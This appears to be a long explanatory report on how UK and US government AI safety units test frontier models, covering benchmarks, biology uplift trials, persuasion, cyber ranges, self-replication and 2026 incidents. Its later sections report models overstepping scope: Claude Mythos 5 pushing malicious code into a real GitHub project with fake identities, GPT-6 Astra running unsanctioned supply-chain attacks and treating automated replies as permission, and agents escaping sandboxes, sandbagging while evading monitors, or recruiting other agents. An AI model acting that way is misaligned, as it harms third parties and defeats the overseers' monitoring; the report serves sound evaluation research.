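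In AITE, some participants supply unpublished data and a task, and others submit models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment, so it doesn't have to send the questions to a developer's servers. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that will list each model's name and score, along with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. The platform opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, so for now AITE is more useful as a trial of the method than as a source of evidence about risk.

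A developer can still fit its model to hidden questions without seeing them, by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and replacing the questions regularly.

When a benchmark is secret, outsiders can't check it for broken questions. On DualChem, the secret chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI, the best models answer about 67% of questions correctly, according to FedScoop. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other questions the models missed through ignorance and how many were faulty. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked DualChem, which is reassuring, but experts also checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed faults. A unit could let independent specialists inspect its questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions once it has stopped using them.

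A unit has much less reason to keep its method secret. It can publish the number of runs, the token limit, the type of scaffold and the scoring rule without revealing any questions, and AISI has called on evaluators to disclose the limits they set. The US government has been less open about its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to release key documents despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders may therefore learn that a model has crossed the classified cyber threshold without learning how many attempts it had or how large its budget was.

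## Testing for biological, chemical and other non-cyber risks

AISI can let a model attack a simulated network, but it can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because a successful test would produce a weapon. Testers instead use substitute measures that they hope track the danger, such as whether a model can answer an expert's question, write a workable plan or help a beginner with harmless laboratory work. Repeating these tests makes the scores more precise, but it can't show how closely they track the danger.

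Testers often begin with one route an attacker might take. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes building a set of tests for the abilities that route requires, then reusing individual tests if a different route becomes more worrying. This keeps the tests relevant, but high scores on separate tests don't prove that anyone could combine the abilities, and a route nobody thought of goes untested.

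### Questions and plans

Expert question sets are the easiest substitute to run, because testers can reuse them on every new model. AISI has two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were outscoring the biology experts by up to 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%.

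Troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to change, are closer to practical help. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology version, and the best models scored a little over 80%. AISI also has a version with photographs like those a beginner might take at the bench. Models first outperformed experts on that version in mid-2025.

These results have made question sets less useful for ruling out danger. When models still scored below experts, a developer could cite the low scores as a reason not to worry. A co-author of a laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that this reasoning no longer works because models now beat experts on most biology question sets. A high score might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it is good at written questions.

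Planning tasks require more from a model. AISI asks it to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and AI graders mark it out of ten. A mark below five means at least one essential component is missing. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, but in 2025 they still struggled with some design work, such as joining DNA sequences in the right order on a computer.

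AISI also compared two similar groups of people without scientific training who tried to write a virology protocol, one using a model and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

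### Whether a beginner benefits

AISI's protocol comparison is an uplift study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports another, on a wider range of computer-based work. Among 57 novices given eight sets of biology tasks, those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

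The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was only about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those figures give a ratio of roughly 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The format probably also kept scores low, since several sets required people to pick every correct statement from a list.

The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The samples were also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 people who could program typically did one coding task each.

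Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A unit that tests only the model may therefore overestimate what novices will achieve with it, and a trial with novices may underestimate what experienced users will achieve.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices do biology work. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran this trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and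 OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so participants used them with fewer protections than ordinary customers would encounter.

The participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

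The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. The ratio of the first rate to the second has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial did find no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that models didn't help.

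Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimates that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This would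 raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%, or to 15% at the top of the interval. These AI models therefore likely give novices some uplift, but a several-fold gain is unlikely.

Models that beat experts on written tests may have added so little in the laboratory because beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Another possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph.

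People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and those who used it more did better. AISI gives no figures for this, and the more capable participants may simply have asked more questions.

### What the trial implies for later models

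The internet group's success rate may be the trial's most lasting result, because specialists had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI and later trials now have a baseline. According to METR, the trial also led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The trial does not set an upper limit on how much 2026 models can help a novice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves. That could remove some of the errors that held people back in the DNA task, though it wouldn't teach anyone to handle cells. Later models probably provide more uplift than those in the trial, but nobody can estimate how much more from the trial's results.

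The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, which are obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous piece of work. It didn't test whether AI helps experts, who start much closer to being able to do harm. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because they are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

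Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, have tested how well a model proposes and refines laboratory experiments, but their work does not measure how much a model helps a beginner.

Time is a bigger obstacle to another trial than money. This one took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology question set and $2.9 million for another. The question sets are far cheaper to reuse, though most have become too easy for new models within months.

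The METR article therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using question sets on each new model in between. This is sensible for a closed model, whose developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it works badly for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

### Self-replication

AISI also looks for abilities that would matter if a model escaped human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself without a person telling it to. A realistic test could leave uncontrolled copies on the internet, so AISI tests the component skills separately in a set of tasks called RepliBench. The skills include passing identity checks for financial services, buying computing power from a cloud provider, obtaining a model's weights, and installing a copy and keeping it running.

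On 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

A model with an average success rate of 60% across the stages of replication has a lower chance of completing them all, because one failure can stop the whole attempt, as on a cyber range. If there are four independent stages and the model gets one try at each, that chance is at most 0.6^4, or about 13%. It is lower if the model is much weaker at some stages than others, or has to avoid detection. AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones.

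The growth in these skills is still worth tracking, particularly because the published figures predate all 2026 models. The figures measure what models can do, and when AISI published them in December 2025, it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

### Persuasion

Testers can get much closer to the real outcome with persuasion, because changing a volunteer's mind about a policy does little harm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that a team from AISI and three universities ran with 6,923 people. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the team later added a follow-up survey.

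In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The software assigned partners at random, and people weren't told which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

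| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can deliver. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Opinions changed more in conditions with more factual claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

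The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is well established.

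When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. They found no lasting effect of either the models or the humans on donations.

The experiments are strong evidence that frontier models are more persuasive than skilled strangers in text conversations with people who have agreed to take part. They are much weaker evidence that a model could swing an election, because a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to it for 14 minutes. Testing models only as released may also miss part of the risk. AISI found earlier that training specifically for persuasion increased persuasiveness more than making a model larger did, and that small open-source models trained this way could rival much larger ones.

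A model that can persuade people on request does not necessarily mislead them in ordinary use. In another AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge by almost exactly as much as people who used a search engine.

### What a government can add

A university can write hard virology questions and run a trial with volunteers, but a government can also draw on knowledge of which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and on intelligence about what particular groups are trying to do and where they are stuck. Specialists with this knowledge can focus a test on the few abilities that matter most. How much a model would help a group depends on what the group already knows, so a model with a mediocre overall score might help more than one with an excellent score. Weapons specialists can also recognise when a plan that would impress an academic reviewer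 wouldn't work.

NIST says that a team at CAISI works with experts from across government to develop and interpret chemical and biological tests "in order to understand impacts on national security". The team also covers models that predict and design biological molecules, which a test built for chatbots could miss.

Neither government has published much about how it uses classified knowledge in these tests, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Withholding them is hard to object to, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker, but it makes these tests as hard for outsiders to check as any other secret benchmark. Some knowledge of methods does circulate. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which brings companies and researchers together to work on measurement, has a group for sharing approaches to chemical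 and biological testing.

### Harms that a capability test cannot find

Some harms depend less on what a model can do than on who uses it, what they use it for, and how many others use it the same way. AISI chose to leave "more diffuse economic or environmental effects" out of its Trends Report.

Testers can look for some signs of discrimination in a model's answers, as AISI did with its experiment on career advice. But whether an employer's recruitment system treats applicants unfairly also depends on the employer's data, the score applicants must reach and the staff who can overrule the system. An investigator therefore needs records of real decisions, broken down by group. Courts and equality regulators can demand these records, and an employer can give them to an auditor.

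NIST's consortium has a group with "Bias Effects" in its name, but ExecutiveGov describes the group's work as tackling misinformation, information leaks and flawed reasoning in models for intelligence analysis. Another group supports ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI and is closer to what investigators of discrimination would need.

A model's effect on jobs is even harder to infer from its test scores. A firm whose accountants get a capable model might dismiss some of them, take on more clients or leave the model unused. Economists study these effects with payroll records, job advertisements and surveys of employers. CAISI's Applied Systems team studies how much AI increases people's productivity at particular tasks. Its results can help with forecasts, but a 30% gain in speed doesn't determine whether a firm will employ fewer people.

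Emotional dependence develops over months of use, so AISI has studied it with surveys and randomised trials. In its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year and 4% did so daily. AISI also studied an online forum for users of an AI companion service. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to the service than most users, so the posts are stronger evidence that dependence exists than of how common it is.

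Dependence on a few suppliers is a feature of a market, and tests of a model don't measure it. If most banks built their services on the same model, a single outage or price rise could affect all of them. Competition authorities can examine market shares and contracts, and financial regulators can ask banks which services they rely on and how they would cope without them. AISI has examined a related trend by classifying more than 1,000 public software tools that connect AI agents to financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents act for themselves, for example by transferring assets. The count covers the tools developers offered, so a regulator would still have to ask banks how much they use them.

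## Why behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in use

A test can measure a model accurately and still be a poor guide to what will happen when people use it. The test environment may be easier or harder than real ones, and the risk also depends on who has the model and what they attack. The model may behave differently because it recognises the test, or it may do things in ordinary work that a test of skill would never reveal.

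### What the cyber ranges left out

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, had automated defences but nobody watching them. According to Help Net Security, AISI also acknowledges that the network was small and had no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. Some of these gaps made the range easier to attack than a real network, and others made it harder.

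| What the range lacked | Likely effect on the success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human defenders | Too high | Nobody could notice the intrusion and shut the model out |
| Real users | Too low | The models could not trick an employee into giving up a password |
| Old, neglected systems | Too low | These often have known flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Internet access | Too low | The models could not look anything up or download tools |
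| Cloud services | Unclear | Cloud companies often protect logins well, but a badly configured account is another way in |
| Realistic size | Unclear | A larger network takes longer to search but contains more mistakes |

The lack of human defenders probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's more than 42, which would have given a security team time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. AISI's older range, The Last Ones, was even more lenient. It did not penalise models for actions that would set off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but until it has results from them, its success rates apply only to attacks that no person is trying to stop.

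Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, allowed for this when interpreting the December result. He wrote that it was not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", Infosecurity Magazine reports. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. Diario TI reports that he also said such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time.

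These statements are compatible, because many organisations have no capable security team. Haigh's judgement about real networks draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations run them, which AISI could not have learned from a range. His claim is also modest, since he gave no figure for the share of networks at risk and would be right even if it were small.

### Trials on real systems

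The British government had tried frontier models on its own software before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly hackathons across nine government organisations. With help from AISI and the NCSC, participants used the models to search the government's published source code for weaknesses.

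They identified 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. One weakness would have let an outsider run code on a system supporting an important digital service by posting a comment. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The total overstates the danger somewhat, because staff already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other controls to contain them. The £32 leaves out staff time, which was a large part of the work because the models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. The trial also had no comparison group of staff working without models. Still, it is good evidence that the ability to find flaws carries over from tests to real software, because nobody had planted these flaws and they were in public code that real attackers can also read.

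A ranking of models on a cyber range may be a less reliable guide to how they rank in use. The Centre concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code when the software around them was well designed. But on Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A department choosing a model to check its code would therefore learn little from the Zero Energy results.

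AISI also used frontier models to attack a copy of its own research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, in which AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' work for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

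This exercise provides some of the evidence about detection that the ranges lack. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of their aggressive behaviour as abnormal. A company's chance of catching an AI attacker may therefore depend heavily on which kind of system it uses. But the exercise covered only one organisation's platform, and an alert stops an attack only if someone acts on it.

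Such trials are worth running because it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context will carry over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. The two British trials provide results from real contexts, though neither involved attacking an organisation whose staff were trying to stop the attack.

### From capability to damage

A capable model does no damage by itself. For misuse to cause harm, the model must be capable of the attack, someone must have access to it, that person must intend harm, the target's defences must be weak enough, and the successful attack must destroy or steal something of value. As a rough formula,

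expected damage = c × a × N × w × L

where c is the chance that the model can carry out the attack, a is the share of would-be attackers who can get the model without effective safeguards, N is the number of would-be attackers, w is the chance that the target's defences fail and L is the average loss from a successful attack.

Suppose 200 groups want to attack, 1% of them can get the model, the model is capable of the attack 90% of the time, and defences fail 20% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.36. Raising capability to 100% increases it only to 0.4. If the developer publishes the model's weights and half the groups obtain it, the expected number rises to 18, although the model is no more capable. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better capability tests add little to an estimate of risk once a model nearly always succeeds.

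A capability test estimates only c, so Zero Energy can't support a claim about how many attacks to expect. Mathur quotes AISI making a similar point about the December result. A criminal would have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and then avoid or outpace anyone defending it.

Governments have to find the other values elsewhere. Safeguard tests and the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best models both provide evidence about access. AISI estimates that this lag is four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A shorter lag raises the risk even if the best models do not improve. Intelligence agencies may know who intends harm, and the NCSC knows something about the state of defences.

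The parts of the formula are also less independent than they look. A better model can defeat stronger defences, so w rises along with c. It may also attract people who would not have tried an attack that needed years of training, which raises N. A government that puts a new test score into last year's estimate therefore needs to revisit the other terms too.

Some people conclude that a capability test is only as good as its **threat model**, the account of who might attack what, and how. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own networks. The puzzles did not suit its risk modelling because, for instance, they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

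The conclusion is right about how to interpret a score. A model's score on one type of attack, whether high or low, is weak evidence about the danger from criminals who would use another type. The conclusion is less convincing as a criticism of testing in general, because a test can reveal things its designers did not think of. On Zero Energy, AISI didn't need to think of the route because it left the models to find one.

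The chain above also covers only one way a model can cause harm. *Path to Astra* lists two that OpenAI's safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action. In the second case, harm can occur without anyone intending it, so the risk depends much more on how the model behaves when its operator has given it an ordinary job.

### When a model recognises the test

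**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Clues might include a fictional company's name, an unusually tidy task or details of the computer the model is running on. In one experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can learn this much could often work out that it is being tested, though the experiment did not establish that knowing this would change its behaviour.

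A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in use if it expects its conduct to be graded, or worse if it takes its targets to be imaginary, because attacking them would hurt nobody.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 raised the second possibility. During a cyber test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and created fake identities to pressure the person who maintained the project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Yet the model appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise.

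AISI then tested whether this belief explained the attack. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead anyway.

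If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have made attacks rarer. But the model may not have accepted the correction. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the targets were simulated, despite the evidence, and it never wrongly argued that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's errors favoured conclusions that let it continue the task.

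Anthropic also replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The setting alone therefore can't explain the attack. Every replay began at a point that Mythos 5 reaches in only some runs, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often it attacks outsiders in general.

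These findings make evaluation awareness harder to measure. The simplest method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related measure, "verbalized metagaming", which covers reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Both methods can detect only what the model writes down. If a model also adopts whichever belief suits its plan, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, its remarks are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

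Examiners can instead change one clue and see whether the behaviour changes, as AISI did with its edited summaries. They can also use material from ordinary work, which should look less like a test. OpenAI, for example, compared models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for patterns that appear mainly during tests. None of these methods can prove that a model was unaware it was being tested, so a careful examiner reports the signs of awareness alongside the result.

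### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the test would then understate its ability. This matters when someone relies on a low score, for example to decide that a model falls below a threshold and needs no extra protection. It casts no doubt on the Astra models' successes at Zero Energy, because a model can't recover an administrator's credential by underperforming.

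OpenAI reported that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they are evidence that it can do so, not that it tends to. But they weaken the argument that a model must be trying its best because nothing in its reasoning suggests otherwise.

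AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods for detecting models that hold back, and published the results in December 2025. In such a game, one team typically prepares a set of models, some of which hold back, and another team tries to identify which ones do.

A simple check is to compare a model's score with what its results on other tests would predict, much as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Examiners can also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but answering hard ones correctly. If they have the access, they can train the model on a few correct answers and see whether its score rises more than so little training could plausibly explain. This requires much deeper access than an ordinary interface provides, and a unit without it should be more cautious about describing a low score as the limit of a model's ability.

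### What models do without being asked

In a propensity test, examiners give the model a legitimate job that leaves it an opportunity to overstep, and count how often it does. A single success is enough to prove a capability, but a propensity is a rate, so examiners need many runs to measure it. Because the rate can change with the wording of the instructions or the difficulty of the job, the runs must resemble real use, and examiners must avoid coaxing the model towards the behaviour they are looking for.

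In September 2026 AISI published a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. It looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The models had a security task with a limited scope, and both the task and the internet around it were simulated. The results, as given in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), were:

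| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. In the simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the task explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

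Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, but people who leave an agent to work overnight may give it a similarly vague answer.

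The differences between the models partly reflect skill. AISI counted completed attacks, and a weak model can't complete one even if it tries. GPT-5.5 completed none, which may make it look more restrained than it is. But skill is probably not the full explanation, because Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate overall, and creating a fake identity takes much less skill than completing an attack.

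AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test. If Astra recognised that the internet was fake, the test's 29.2% rate might be higher than its rate against real targets. It might also be lower, if the model behaved better because it knew it was being tested. AISI says only that its review of the transcripts, together with earlier incidents, suggests the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

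OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the simulation based on staff coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both this finding and AISI's apparently conflicting result could be right, because OpenAI sampled ordinary programming work, while AISI chose a situation in which earlier models had gone wrong. Astra could misbehave less often in everyday use and more often in the rare situations AISI tested. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide to typical work, and AISI's to what a company should prepare for when it gives an agent a difficult security job.

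Training can also contaminate propensity tests. Developers use honeypots, tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. If a model has trained on similar situations, it may recognise the temptation and resist it without being better behaved in general. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify which evaluations it had built after training and how its honeypot test related to that training. The revised card also states that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

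AISI thinks examiners can learn a lot by building tests from past incidents, and could do much more of it. However, this method finds repeats of known failures. AISI calls finding new ones "an urgent and open technical question".

### When tests reached real systems

The incidents that prompted this work were failures of testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped one of the company's internal cyber evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

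AISI's incident had a different cause. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and that they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

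Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These percentages are not reliable estimates of either model's tendency to overstep, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into the GitHub project.

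The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. But it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that an alert person, not a technical barrier, prevented it. AISI's security staff discovered the activity when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had begun days earlier.

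AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour: the task was hard, a mistake in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, and nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. OpenAI points out that the instructions did identify the networks in scope and name several systems that were out of scope. AISI concedes that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

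In AISI's July study of cheating, one model had already tried to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had misconfigured the model's task, which made it impossible to solve, and said the attempt might have worked against less secure infrastructure. Ranges such as Zero Energy, which may have no route to the target, therefore need especially strong isolation.

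AISI's threat model was also out of date at the time of the July incident. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had considered what an attacker could do with the internet, but did not anticipate that an agent would use it to target real people.

### What changed in test practice

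AISI's new principle is that containment should hold even if a model tries to leave the test environment. It now requires its testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is building finer controls over what agents can reach, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

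Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access. AISI's own wording allows for exceptions, so it is the safer account to follow. AISI did disable internet access for Zero Energy, which made the tests safer but less realistic, since a real attacker would normally be online.

Developers have tightened their procedures too. OpenAI says it has isolated its internal work on Astra and similar models more strictly and monitors everything the models do, including their written reasoning. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. AISI's follow-up study exposed a weakness in this kind of monitoring. When a model's reasoning wrongly describes real targets as simulated, a harmful action can look harmless to whoever checks the reasoning. Anthropic maintains that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos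 5's behaviour immediately.

AISI planned for METR to independently review its incident, and has begun looking for similar behaviour in its past tests. It had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time it published its technical report, according to iTnews. In December 2025, AISI had reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The old transcripts should help show whether the models changed in 2026 or earlier ones had also overstepped unnoticed.

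## Whether governments have the staff, money and computing power

After AISI's agents attacked real people in July 2026, the unit had to strengthen its containment, build better monitoring and search tens of thousands of old transcripts, while new models kept arriving for testing. This work takes skilled people, whom governments find hard to hire. AISI has several times as much money as CAISI, but both units are small compared with the companies whose models they test.

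### The people one examination needs

Testing a single model takes several kinds of specialist. Machine-learning engineers build the scaffold and work out how to get the model to perform at its best. Security researchers design the cyber tests and interpret what the model did, and people who have run company networks make a cyber range realistic. Biologists and chemists write and mark questions in their own fields. Statisticians work out how many test runs are needed to support a claim. Infrastructure engineers host the tests, protect the secret questions and stop agents from escaping the test environment. Someone also has to negotiate access with the developer and explain the results to officials who are unfamiliar with transcripts.

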